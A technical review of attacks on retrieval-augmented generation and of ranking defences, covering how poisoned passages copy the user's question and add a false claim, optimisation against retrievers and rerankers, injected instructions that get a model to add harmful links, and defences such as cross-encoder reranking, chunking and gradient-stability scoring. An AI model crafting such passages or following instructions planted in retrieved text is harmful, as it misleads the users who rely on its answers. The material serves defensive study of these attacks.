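# Ranking retrieved passages so that poisoned, query-mimicking text does not dominate

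## How a retrieval pipeline ranks passages, and where an attacker can intervene

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system picks passages from an outside collection, and a language model uses them to answer a question. Developers adopt it because a model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data and has gaps in specialist fields. In *GRADA*, Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) measured the gain on Natural Questions, a public set of questions that people typed into Google and that Wikipedia can answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo matched the reference answer 23.7% of the time from memory and 58.6% of the time with retrieved passages.

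Retrieval makes the collection part of the model's input, so anyone who can add text to the collection may be able to steer the answer. Search systems choose passages mainly by how closely they match the query, so a passage that copies the query is likely to rank high. Robust ranking is the attempt to keep such passages from crowding out the rest. The methods covered here combine a relevance score, which measures how well a passage matches the query, with inter-document consistency, the degree to which a passage resembles, ranks like or agrees with the other retrieved passages.

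### From the collection to the answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the attack that most later work uses as its test case. The paper's running example is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" Suppose a user asks a system built on Wikipedia this question.

Before a question arrives, software splits every article into passages, a step called chunking. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, simply split a 2018 copy of the English Wikipedia every 100 words, without overlap, and got 21,015,324 passages. When the question comes in, the retriever scores every passage for relevance and returns the M highest as the candidate pool. A reranker may then reorder the pool and keep the best n. Zheng and colleagues retrieve ten passages and keep five, while Zou and colleagues use no reranker by default and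 take the top five. The system pastes these n passages, called the context, into a prompt with the question, and the model uses a passage on Sam Altman's post at OpenAI to answer "Sam Altman".

An attacker's text has to survive each of these steps. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* that most attack studies leave out chunking and reranking, although deployed systems commonly have both. Chunking matters because the retriever scores pieces of a document rather than the whole. To measure how much query similarity is lost when a document is split, Nie and colleagues divide the similarity of its best piece by that of the whole document. For documents made with the PoisonedRAG method, the median ratio was 0.319 at their smallest chunk size, 128. The ratio is presumably this low because these documents were much longer than Zou and colleagues' original PoisonedRAG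 texts, in which the misleading part ran to about 30 words and would usually fit, with the question, inside one 100-word passage. If so, chunking hinders an attacker who spreads material over a long page much more than one who writes briefly.

### How a passage gets its score

The older family of retrievers matches words that the query and passage share. Its standard formula, BM25, raises a passage's score for each query word it contains. Rare words count more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long passages are marked down because they contain more words of every kind. The method is fast and easy to inspect, but it matches related texts poorly when they use different vocabulary, as Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. A passage that opens by repeating the example question contains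 all of its words, while "Altman has run the company since 2019" answers the question but shares almost no words with it.

Dense retrievers compare meanings instead, or at least an approximation to meaning. A neural network, the encoder, turns the query into a list of numbers (a vector, or embedding) and does the same for each passage, and training places texts on the same matter near one another. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For a query vector q and a passage vector p,

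cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

where q · p is the dot product, the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖q‖ is the length of the vector. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With q = (3, 4) and p = (4, 3) the dot product is 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96.

Some retrievers skip the division and rank by the dot product alone, so a passage can gain rank through the length of its vector as well as its direction. If p doubles to (8, 6), for example, its direction and the cosine stay the same, but the dot product rises from 24 to 48. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared thirteen attacks and seven defences in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They found dot-product retrieval particularly vulnerable and attributed this to the extra room the measure gives an attacker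 to optimise. Zou and colleagues used the dot product by default.

A dense retriever of this kind is a bi-encoder, which encodes the query and each passage separately. This makes search over millions of passages practical, because the operator can compute all the passage vectors in advance and needs only one new vector per query. The drawback is that the encoder compresses each passage without access to the query. A cross-encoder takes the query and one passage as a single input and outputs a score for the pair, so the score can reflect how each word of the query relates to each word of the passage. None of this can be computed before the query arrives, and every pair requires a full run of the network. Pipelines therefore use cross-encoders only to rerank the candidate pool.

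Nie and colleagues also observe that cross-encoders favour passages that are locally coherent and contain an answer, while a bi-encoder may give a high score to any passage on a similar topic. A passage stuffed with query terms can therefore get through the retriever but be ranked low by the reranker. A fluent paragraph that names the wrong chief executive is coherent and contains an answer, so it can score well on both. BM25, cosine similarity and the cross-encoder's score all measure relevance, which doesn't depend on whether the answer is true.

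### What the attacker can do

"Query manipulation" has two meanings in this literature. In the main one, the attacker leaves the user's query unchanged and plants text in the collection that imitates a query users are likely to send. In the other, the query itself is changed by a typing error, a paraphrase or malicious rewording. Li and colleagues test such changes separately from poisoning, and Zhang and colleagues exclude them from their threat model as a form of jailbreaking.

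Planting text requires some write access, but often not much. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, anyone can publish a web page that a crawler may collect, and an employee can add a file to a company's internal store. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. The question-answering experiments start from a collection that already contains the poisoned passages, so they do not test how long such edits would last or whether they would still be there when an operator next copies the site.

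Papers define black-box and white-box attackers differently. In Zou and colleagues' work, a black-box attacker can neither inspect the retriever nor query it, while a white-box attacker can read its parameters, which is realistic when the operator uses a public model. Neither attacker can read the collection or access the language model. In Nie and colleagues' work, a white-box attacker works on a surrogate, an open model of the same family as the victim's, and a black-box attacker may query the reranker and see its scores. Black-box results from different papers are therefore not comparable until one has checked whether and how each attacker could query the system. In targeted attacks, the attacker knows the question, or a similar one, in advance.

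The effectiveness of any defence that compares passages with one another depends heavily on how many passages the attacker can add. Zou and colleagues add five for each target question and retrieve five. In their black-box tests on Natural Questions, with a collection of 2.7 million texts, about 96% of the retrieved passages were poisoned, leaving almost no benign text for comparison. GPT-3.5 gave the attacker's answer to 92 of 100 questions. Zheng and colleagues consider this test unrealistic and add only one poisoned passage per question; the attacker's answer then appeared in 55.7% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses. In their main experiments, Dekel and colleagues put the poisoned passage directly into the context, which isolates the model's resistance to it but does not measure how often it would have been retrieved.

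Zhang and colleagues distinguish three aims an attacker may have. The attacker may want one particular wrong answer to one question ("Tim Cook", in the running example), a refusal such as "I don't know", or a refusal whenever the query contains some trigger phrase. Other attackers want the model to pass on an advertisement or a harmful link. Most of the ranking defences address attacks that seek a particular wrong answer.

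### The test questions

Nearly all the experiments use the same three public question sets, each with its own collection of texts. Natural Questions has 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. MS MARCO has 8,841,823 texts from web pages, and its questions come from users of Microsoft's Bing search engine. HotpotQA has 5,233,329 texts, also from Wikipedia, and its questions are "multi-hop", meaning that the answer depends on facts from two different articles.

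This last property makes HotpotQA the hardest of the three for any method that rewards passages for resembling their neighbours. Zheng and colleagues give the example "Are Random House Tower and 888 7th Avenue both used for real estate?" The system needs one passage about each building, and the two need not be much alike. Their candidate pool also held passages on two other Manhattan office towers, 1540 Broadway and 750 Seventh Avenue, which don't help answer the question but closely resemble the passage on 888 7th Avenue. The poisoned passage named both buildings, as the question did. A method that favours similar passages may therefore keep one about an irrelevant building and discard one of the two it needs. This problem is rare in Natural Questions, where one passage is normally enough and several others in the collection may repeat the same fact.

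### How success is counted

Most of the results use three measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked questions on which the attacker gets the outcome he wanted. Exact match (EM) is the share of questions on which the model's answer equals the reference answer. Clean accuracy is the system's accuracy when the collection contains no poison, measured by EM or a looser test. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes the system less reliable for its users even if no attack ever occurs.

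In computing ASR, Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the target answer appears anywhere in the response as a string. They reject exact match (EM) because it would treat "Sam Altman" and "The CEO of OpenAI is Sam Altman" as different answers. Zheng and colleagues use the same criterion for ASR but score correctness by EM, which is stricter. A full sentence containing the right name is therefore not counted as correct, even though one containing the attacker's target name counts as a successful attack. Their prompt reduces this problem by asking for answers of one or two words.

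When a paper measures both accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) by string matching, the two can add up to more than 100%, because a single response can contain both the correct answer and the attacker's. For example, "One source names Tim Cook, but the CEO is Sam Altman" counts towards both. Dekel and colleagues score this way, and report an accuracy of 0.43 and an ASR of 0.62 on TriviaQA with two poisoned passages among five and no defence. These add up to 1.05, so at least 5% of the responses contained both answers. *BiRD* (2026), which proposes a ranking defence, also uses string matching for both measures, and one pair of its figures adds up to 1.21, so at least 21% of those responses contained both. *Architecture Matters* (2026) avoids the overlap by counting an attack as successful only if the response conveys the target answer and does not give the correct one.

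String matching can also count a refusal as a successful attack. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that a search for the target answer "no" will find it inside "I do not know". Zou and colleagues checked their string-matching results by hand on Natural Questions, and the two measurements were within eight percentage points of each other for every model they compared. Dahal and Xiong (2026) found a much wider gap in *Prevented is Not Protected*. On 100 HotpotQA questions with one poisoned passage each and no defence, the target string appeared in 60 responses, but a language model acting as judge found that only 35 endorsed the target (it was unsure about nine). The string appeared in 17 of the 100 cases even when the collection contained no poison.

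The two findings are probably compatible. Zou and colleagues filled the context with poisoned passages, so the model had no other answer to mention. With a single poisoned passage among benign ones, the model can compare and report conflicting answers. If so, string matching is least reliable in the mixed contexts where a ranking defence can help. Using a model as the judge is also imperfect. Dahal and Xiong's judge agreed with human labels in 64 of the 69 cases it decided, and it left another 26 undecided.

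The scoring method can reverse the conclusion about whether a defence works. Dahal and Xiong compared defended and undefended responses to the same questions, both with and without poison. One defence they tested was their adaptation of TrustRAG, which filters the retrieved passages and then has the model resolve conflicts among them. By string matching, it appeared useless on the HotpotQA questions because it removed the target string from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others, leaving the total at 60. When they read those 40 cases, they found that 16 of the 20 removals were genuine, but only six of the 20 new responses endorsed the attacker's answer. In the other 14, the model mentioned the answer in order to question or reject it.

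## How poisoned passages are made to match a query

People have written text to climb rankings since the early days of web search. Some site owners stuffed their pages with popular search terms, and others built link farms, groups of pages that link to one another to inflate their apparent authority. Zheng and colleagues, who outline this history, report that stuffed pages often had unnatural language and a very high density of keywords, and that researchers used these signs to detect them. A web spammer only needed the page to rank high enough for people to see it, but someone who poisons a RAG collection also has to change what a language model writes, and stuffing a passage with search terms does not help with that.

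### Two conditions and a text in two parts

Zou and colleagues state the attacker's problem as an optimisation. The attacker has T target questions Q₁ to Q_T, wants the answer Rᵢ to each question Qᵢ, and adds a set of passages G to the collection D so as to maximise

(1/T) Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ, D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ ]

E(Qᵢ, D ∪ G) stands for the n passages that the retriever returns from the enlarged collection, and 1[·] equals 1 when the model gives the target answer and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the ASR. An attacker who can neither read the collection nor run the system's language model cannot compute it, so Zou and colleagues replace it with two conditions that each passage must meet. The retrieval condition is that the retriever ranks the passage among the top n for the question. The generation condition is that a language model gives the target answer when the passage is its only context.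 A passage that meets the generation condition is more likely to succeed when other passages are present, but it is not guaranteed to.

The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. PoisonedRAG gets round this by joining two pieces of text, P = S ⊕ I, in which S secures retrieval and I carries the false claim. A language model writes I, and Zou and colleagues needed only one to three queries to GPT-4, on average, for each passage. In the black-box version S is simply the target question. In the white-box version the attacker uses the retriever's parameters to look for a better S:

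S* = argmax_S sim( f_q(Q), f_p(S ⊕ I) )

where f_q and f_p are the retriever's encoders for queries and passages. Zou and colleagues search with HotFlip, a method that uses the encoder's gradients (how the score would respond to a small change in each part of the input) to pick word substitutions that raise the similarity.

An example from the appendix to Zheng and colleagues' paper illustrates the black-box version. The question is "When did the apple iphone se come out?" Two poisoned passages open with those words and then give the release date as 15 April 2015, one of them citing an "Apple archive". Apple released the phone in March 2016. The two benign passages are about the right product, but neither gives its release date. One lists software features and the other describes storage sizes, and the dates in them are from March 2017. A careful person with only these four passages might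 well answer 2015 too.

The attack works partly because few passages in a real collection answer one particular question and do nothing else, so a text written for that purpose has little competition. *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from Natural Questions, about the number of episodes in season four of the television series *Chicago Fire*. The best match in the original collection was a note about audience ratings, which scored 1.216 with Contriever, the dense retriever that most of these experiments use. A poisoned passage with the wrong number scored 1.406.

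Zou and colleagues also planted each part of the passage alone, which shows how much each contributes. They again added five passages per question and retrieved five, with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model. Each cell below gives the share of retrieved passages that were poisoned, then the ASR.

| Content of the poisoned passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
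| False claim only | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |
| Question and false claim | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |

On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, copying the question into the poisoned passages at least doubles their share of the context. On HotpotQA it does not increase their share, presumably because those questions name their subjects in full and any passage that answers one will repeat most of its wording. A filter that searched for the literal question would therefore miss an equally effective HotpotQA attack that leaves the question out.

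The match need not be exact in the other sets either. When GPT-4 reworded the target questions before retrieval, the poisoned share on Natural Questions fell only from 96% to 83%, and the ASR from 97% to 87%. The ASR dropped more against an agent, a language model that decides for itself what to search for and when to stop. It was 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO. Part of this drop could be because an agent may search for a short phrase, such as the title of a series, which resembles the copied question less closely.

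Enlarging the collection gave almost no protection. With 21 million Wikipedia passages instead of 2.7 million, the black-box attack still succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions targets. Poisoned passages entered the context for only 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, so an operator who checks the system with ordinary questions is unlikely to notice anything wrong.

### Knowing the retriever

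Access to the retriever's parameters helps an attacker get poisoned passages retrieved but does little for the attack as a whole. On MS MARCO, the white-box version raised the poisoned share of the context from 89% to 94%, while the attack success rate (ASR) with PaLM 2 went from 91% to 90%. On HotpotQA, where every retrieved passage was already poisoned, the ASR fell from 99% to 94%. Zou and colleagues suspect that HotFlip's substitutions slightly damage the meaning of the text. They also suggest that a readable copy of the question may help persuade the model, though Zheng and colleagues' later tests disagree on this point.

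Corpus poisoning, an attack from 2023, relies entirely on this kind of optimisation. It aims to make the retriever return the same passage for many unrelated questions, so the attacker need not know in advance what users will ask. The resulting text is a string of meaningless characters. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, such text made up at least 97% of the retrieved passages on all three question sets, yet the model gave the attacker's answer at most 3% of the time because the text contained no answer. Such a passage could still do harm by displacing useful ones, which the ASR does not measure.

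### One passage instead of five

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* objects that five passages per question is a generous allowance for an attacker, and proposes CorruptRAG, which seeks a chosen wrong answer with only one. Zheng and colleagues apply the same one-passage limit to four attacks: the black-box and white-box versions of PoisonedRAG, the prompt injection attack (PIA), and Phantom. PIA keeps the part of the passage that gets it retrieved but replaces the false claim with an instruction to the language model, for example to include a harmful link in its answer. Phantom takes effect only when the user's query contains a trigger phrase, so the attacker can target a topic or a name and doesn't have to predict the full question.

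The table gives their results for GPT-3.5-Turbo without any defence. In the last two columns, the first figure is the percentage of questions for which the poisoned passage reached the context, and the second is the ASR.

| Attack | Attacker's access to the retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | None | 99% / 55.7% | 98% / 46.5% |
| PoisonedRAG with HotFlip | Parameters | 99% / 55.0% | 99% / 42.5% |
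| PIA | None | 96% / 98.0% | 89% / 88.0% |
| Phantom | Parameters | 94% / 88.7% | 65% / 67.7% |

Passages from both versions of PoisonedRAG almost always got into the context, and the model then gave the false answer about half the time. With PIA, the retrieval rate and the attack success rate (ASR) are nearly equal. (The ASR is slightly higher in one case, probably because the figures come from different runs.) GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore followed the injected instruction almost every time the context included one, and the attack failed mainly when the retriever left the passage out. Phantom shows nearly the same pattern.

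The difference was larger with a stronger model, GPT-4o. PoisonedRAG's ASR on Natural Questions fell to 29.3%, about half the figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but PIA still reached 95.7%. Both model versions date from 2024. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) points to training methods and input filters that have since made injected instructions less effective, so these levels may overstate the danger to a current system. For the models that Zheng and colleagues tested, though, nearly all the protection against an injected instruction has to come from keeping it out of the context, whereas benign passages and the model's own knowledge already provide some protection against a false claim.

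Prompt injection succeeded less often in Zou and colleagues' tests, with an attack success rate of 62% on Natural Questions even though they planted five passages per question. They put the target question inside the instruction, and poisoned passages made up only 73% of the context. The wording that gets a passage retrieved therefore matters as much for an instruction as for a false claim. Other attacks target later stages of the pipeline by editing a passage to raise its reranker score or to resemble neighbouring passages.

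### Changing the query instead

In the other kind of query manipulation, the attacker alters the user's question and may not need to plant any text. Amirshahi and colleagues describe earlier attacks that add a short, optimised string to the query so that a particular misleading passage ranks at the top.

In *GraphRAG-LTM*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study such changes in graph-based RAG. These systems extract statements of the form (subject, relation, object), called triplets, from the passages and join them into a graph. The retriever finds "seed" passages for the query, and the system then follows their triplets to further evidence. If a seed passage drops out of the ranking, the system may also lose the evidence connected to it.

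The attack replaces up to five words of the query to push the original seed passages down the ranking, while keeping an automatic similarity score between the old and new wording at 0.8 or above. The attacker wants to make the answer worse, without aiming for a particular wrong answer. Tang and colleagues measured the damage by answer F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer, and averaged it over three multi-hop question sets and three retrievers. With Llama3-8B as the language model, the average F1 was 30.8 without an attack. It fell to 19.8 when the attacker could see only the rankings, and to 14.7 when the attacker could also use the retriever's gradients. Deleting 5% of the triplets in each query's evidence graph, chiefly those that link different documents, lowered the average a little further, to 13.9. Under PoisonedRAG, which they ran for comparison, the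 average was 25.7.

Worse ranking probably does not explain all of this. In the closer analysis of HotpotQA, the attacker who saw only rankings lowered the quality of the answers, but the score for retrieving the supporting facts fell only from 0.383 to 0.379. Some of the damage may have come from the altered question itself, since a similarity score of 0.8 does not guarantee that two questions have the same answer.

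The weakest attacker Tang and colleagues consider is an outside user of a service that displays its ranked sources, but such a user would spoil only his own answers. To harm anyone else, the attacker must be able to change other people's queries before they reach the system. Amirshahi and colleagues consider attacks of this kind impractical without that access. Reranking offers limited help against an attacker who has it, because a reranker cannot restore a passage that never entered the candidate pool.

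### True and false passages in the same context

The effect of a poisoned passage depends partly on its position in the context. Zheng and colleagues tested this by placing a single PoisonedRAG passage at different points among the retrieved passages, with and without the copied question.

| Poisoned passage | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As retrieved | 59.0% | 56.0% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
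| Copied question removed | 66.0% | 61.0% | 51.0% | 59.3% |
| Moved to the middle | 59.0% | 54.0% | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| Moved to the middle, copied question removed | 63.0% | 51.0% | 34.0% | 49.3% |

Removing the copied question did not weaken the attack. The average attack success rate rose by five points when the poisoned passage kept its position and barely changed when it was moved to the middle. The question helps the attacker by getting the passage retrieved, but these results are evidence against Zou and colleagues' suggestion that it also helps persuade the model, at least when only one passage is poisoned.

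Zheng and colleagues compare the effect of position to "lost in the middle", the tendency of language models to make less use of material in the middle of a long context. The evidence for the effect is uneven. With the question in place, moving the passage made no difference on HotpotQA and lowered the attack's success by two points on Natural Questions, so the drop in the average comes almost entirely from MS MARCO. Each set had only 100 questions, too few for a gap of two or three points to mean much. A reranker that moves a poisoned passage down the list without removing it may therefore help, but not reliably.

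Su and colleagues gave language models ten passages, one to five of them poisoned, and the quality of the answers declined steadily as the number of poisoned passages rose. They then kept one poisoned passage and added more and more passages from the original collection, which barely helped. They hypothesise that the damage depends on the number of poisoned passages rather than their share of the context, at least when the total is small.

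Zou and colleagues kept five poisoned passages per HotpotQA question and raised the number of passages retrieved from five to fifty, and the ASR fell from 99% to 41%. Dilution clearly had some effect, but this is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. The five-passage context contained no benign text, and a fifty-passage context is much more likely to include a passage with the correct answer. By contrast, the passages Su and colleagues added were often merely on the right topic, and a model given just one such passage and no poison could do worse than with no passage at all.

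They also tried the opposite remedy, adding what they call guiding passages, which a language model wrote to lead directly to the correct answer. These consistently offset the poison, and helped most when there was a lot of it. An operator cannot add such passages without already knowing the answer. Still, the contrast suggests that a benign passage protects the model mainly when it states the right answer as plainly as the poisoned passage states the wrong one. Telling the model to be sceptical of the context helped the more capable models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but could make weaker ones like GPT-3.5 worse.

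Amirshahi and colleagues studied these issues in medicine, where a wrong answer can injure someone and developers have trained models to resist misinformation. They took 49 questions from two public test collections, 22 about COVID-19 and 27 about other treatments. For each question, human assessors had already marked web documents as helpful or harmful based on whether they agreed with the medical consensus. The researchers added misleading documents from an earlier project, in which language models had reworded harmful pages, inverted the facts in helpful ones, or written new arguments for the wrong conclusion.

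They also varied how the user asked. The neutral form was a plain question, such as "Can dupixent treat eczema?" In the other two forms, the user leaned towards the right or wrong answer by citing a doctor's advice or expressing disbelief. A second language model then judged whether each response took the correct side.

Without any documents, GPT-4.1 answered 88.9% of the 27 general questions correctly when they were worded neutrally and 66.7% when the wording leaned towards the wrong answer. The difference is only six questions, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. One helpful document raised these figures to 98.2% and 93.0%, which largely removed the influence of the wording. Even when the user leaned towards the right answer, one harmful document lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 50.9%. GPT-5 did no better, at 47.4%. Those harmful pages were written by ordinary people, not attackers.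 Documents that a language model wrote from scratch to support the wrong conclusion did even more damage. Misinformation about COVID-19 misled the models less than misinformation about other treatments, which Amirshahi and colleagues attribute to safety training.

In the single-document tests, the model had no other document to compare against. In further tests, GPT-4.1 received helpful and harmful material together, in pairs and in pools of ten excerpts. Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that a model can stay reliable as long as helpful evidence is also present. If that holds outside medicine, a ranking method can help without catching every poisoned passage, provided it keeps a passage with the correct answer in the context.

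## Judging each passage on its own

A pipeline can try to detect a poisoned passage by examining only that passage and the query. This check doesn't depend on the other retrieved passages, so it can still work when most of them are poisoned and comparing passages would favour the attacker. The most obvious approach is to use a better relevance model. Other methods keep the existing model and test whether a high score stays high after a small disturbance, on the theory that text written to fool a retriever gets its score in an unusual way.

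### Stronger relevance models

Zheng and colleagues tested two existing rerankers as defences on Natural Questions, with one poisoned passage per question. BGE-reranker is a cross-encoder, and HLATR combines features from the retrieval and reranking stages. Neither helped against PoisonedRAG. With either one, the poisoned passage stayed in the context for 100% of the questions, compared with 99% without a reranker. But against PIA, the prompt injection attack, BGE-reranker lowered this share from 96% to 47%.

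The difference is probably due to the text that accompanies the query-like wording. In a PIA passage, this text is an instruction to the language model. It doesn't answer the question, so a cross-encoder can give the passage a lower score. In a PoisonedRAG passage, the text is a fluent answer, which a cross-encoder tends to score highly whether or not it is true. Even the result for PIA is only a partial success, because GPT-3.5-Turbo followed nearly every injected instruction that reached it. An attacker could still expect to succeed on nearly half of the questions.

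Nie and colleagues' results look far better for the defender. They ran the same attacks on a pipeline with only a retriever and on one that also had chunking and a reranker. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), the share of responses that match the attacker's answer, on Natural Questions with GPT-4o. RAG Paradox is a black-box attack from 2025, and Joint-GCG tunes its text against the retriever and the language model together. CRCP is Nie and colleagues' own attack.

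| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 88.20% | 13.25% |
| RAG Paradox | 90.17% | 15.13% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.33% | 32.16% |
| CRCP | 92.81% | 92.19% |

Chunking is more likely than reranking to have stopped the PoisonedRAG passages in Nie and colleagues' test, given that BGE-reranker could not remove such passages in Zheng and colleagues' test. Nie and colleagues used chunks of 128 to 512 characters, or very roughly 20 to 85 words. A cut can separate the copied question from the false claim, and a cross-encoder then scores neither chunk as a good answer. At 128 characters, even the short texts of the original PoisonedRAG would usually be split in two. At 512, most of those would stay whole, yet the best chunk of Nie and colleagues' PoisonedRAG documents still kept only about 71% of the full document's similarity to the query, which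 further suggests that these documents were longer than the originals. Their comparison is good evidence that chunking and reranking together stop long documents written without either in mind, but weak evidence that a reranker can recognise a short false passage.

### Attacks that allow for the reranker

CRCP, short for chunk-aware and rerank-consistent poisoning, removes even the first advantage. The attacker revises a language model's draft to do well on four measures at once: similarity to the query under the retriever, the reranker's score, coherence within each chunk, and stability when the chunk boundaries move.

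The extra measures account for most of the attack's success. When Nie and colleagues optimised for the retriever alone, the ASR was 14.2%, about the same as for PoisonedRAG. Removing the coherence measure from the full attack lowered the ASR from 92.2% to 43.4%, removing the reranker's score lowered it to 55.8%, and removing boundary stability lowered it to 61.3%. Nie and colleagues call the reranker's score the most important of these, although coherence matters more by their own figures. It is also hard to explain why cutting the weight of the reranker's score to a quarter of its normal value lowered the ASR to 45.3%, further than removing the score altogether. The exact figures should therefore be treated with some caution, but the general pattern makes sense, because both stages are built to find self-contained answers and the attack's false answers are self-contained.

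Smaller chunks still make CRCP slightly less successful. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the ASR was 89–94% with 512-character chunks and 80–85% with 128-character chunks. Late chunking at 128 characters lowered it to 70–74%. In this method, the encoder processes the whole document before dividing it, so the surrounding text influences each chunk's vector. Four published defences that act on the retrieved passages or on how the model uses them left the ASR between 69% and 84%.

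A reranker appears to help less against a second attack, *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026). The attack takes a genuine passage that already ranks first for the question and adjusts its wording so that it will still rank high after text is added. A language model then adds a false sentence in the passage's style. With one such passage per question in a collection of 361,000 passages, the poisoned passage ranked in the top ten for 84.6% of Natural Questions queries. As judged by GPT-4, Llama-2-7B-Chat endorsed the false answer for 57.5% of the queries.

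SilentRetrieval's passages also read naturally. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text's words, is a common test for machine-made gibberish. SilentRetrieval's passages averaged 32.4, close to the 28.4 of ordinary ones, while Joint-GCG's averaged 156.3. A filter that rejected everything above 50 caught 94.2% of Joint-GCG's passages but only 8.7% of SilentRetrieval's.

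Qian then added a small cross-encoder to the pipeline, and later let the attacker optimise against a cross-encoder of the same kind. In the table, the first figure is the share of queries with the poisoned passage in the top ten, and the second is the attack success rate (ASR) as scored by the judge.

| Pipeline | Original attack | Attack adapted to the reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever only | 84.6% / 57.5% | – |
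| Dense retriever and reranker | 73.2% / 46.8% | 79.4% / 51.2% |
| Dense retriever, BM25 and reranker | 67.3% / 41.5% | 71.6% / 44.1% |

The reranker lowered the hit rate by 11.4 points. The adapted attack raised it again by 6.2 points, but each passage took 42 minutes to produce instead of 15. MonoT5-base, a reranker with ten times as many parameters as the cross-encoder in the table, helped somewhat more against the original attack, lowering the hit rate to 68.4%. Qian did not adapt the attack to MonoT5-base, so its advantage against an informed attacker is unknown.

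A reranker hindered SilentRetrieval but did nothing to PoisonedRAG in Zheng and colleagues' test, possibly because the two attacks build their passages differently. Nearly every word of a PoisonedRAG passage either repeats the question or answers it. A SilentRetrieval passage is about a hundred words of other material with one false sentence at the end, and a cross-encoder may well prefer a benign passage that answers the question more directly. If so, the reranker penalises the subtler text for being less direct, not for being false.

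### Testing whether a score is fragile

A passage can score high because all of it concerns the subject of the query, or because a few words pull its vector towards the query while the rest is about something else. A single relevance score doesn't distinguish these cases, but removing a few words and scoring the passage again might. The score should change little in the first case and a lot in the second.

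*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) turns this idea into a reranking method that needs no training. The method starts with the ordinary cosine similarity s between the query and the passage, then scores the pair R more times, each with a mild random disturbance. One kind of disturbance hides about 10% of the passage's tokens (words or pieces of words), and the other switches off random parts of the encoder. Yin and colleagues got their best results using both, with R = 20.

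In each run, the method records a probe gradient, a list of numbers that gives how much the similarity would change if each of a small set of the retriever's parameters changed slightly. The parameters themselves stay fixed. The gradient serves as a kind of fingerprint of how the encoder arrived at its score, and the method then measures how much this fingerprint varies from run to run. Call the gradient in run r gᵣ and the average over all runs ḡ. The first signal, consistency, is

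Rep = ‖ḡ‖ / √( (1/R) Σᵣ ‖gᵣ‖² )

(leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). It equals 1 when all the gradients are identical and approaches 0 when they cancel out. The passage receives a penalty of −log Rep.

The second signal, dispersion, measures how far individual runs stray from the average:

devᵣ = ‖gᵣ − ḡ‖ / ‖ḡ‖,  cᵣ = exp(−α · devᵣ)

A run's stability cᵣ is near 1 if the run is close to the average and near 0 if it is far from it. The method takes the tenth percentile of the R stability values, so that a few bad runs count against a passage but a single odd one does not. From this value, c, it computes −log(c)/c, which grows very quickly as c falls, and compresses the result so that the penalty never exceeds a ceiling C. Yin and colleagues set α to 4 and C to 6.

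Finally, a gate w decides how much of the two penalties to apply:

s̃ = s − w · (P_dispersion + P_consistency),  w = σ(s − μ)

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and μ is a score near the top of the pool's range. In a pool of 55 passages, μ is roughly the eighth-highest score. The gate is meant to concentrate the correction on passages with a real chance of entering the context.

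An invented example with only two runs shows the size of each step, taking μ as 0.70.

| | Steady passage | Unsteady passage |
|---|---|---|
| Original similarity | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Gradients in the two runs | (10, 1) and (10, −1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Consistency | 0.995 | 0.707 |
| Consistency penalty | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| Deviation from the average | 0.1 | 1 |
| Dispersion penalty | 0.54 | 5.84 |
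| Gate | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| New score | 0.43 | −2.50 |

The unsteady passage had the higher similarity but ends up far below the steady one. Nearly all of the change comes from the dispersion penalty, which can approach 6, while a cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. With these settings, stability can easily outweigh relevance, and a benign passage whose gradients vary will also drop in the ranking. The gate in the formula always lies between 0.12 and 0.88, because two cosine similarities can never differ by more than 2. For differences of a few tenths it stays near one half, as in the example. Its effect is therefore weaker than Yin and colleagues suggest when they describe it as close to 1 for passages far above μ and close to 0 for passages far below.

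Why should poisoned text be unsteady? Yin and colleagues offer a simple model in which each gradient has a stable part u, a concentrated part a that depends on a few sensitive features, and some noise. A disturbance knocks out the concentrated part with probability ρ. The consistency signal is then approximately

Rep² ≈ ‖u + (1−ρ)a‖² / ( ‖u + (1−ρ)a‖² + ρ(1−ρ)‖a‖² + noise )

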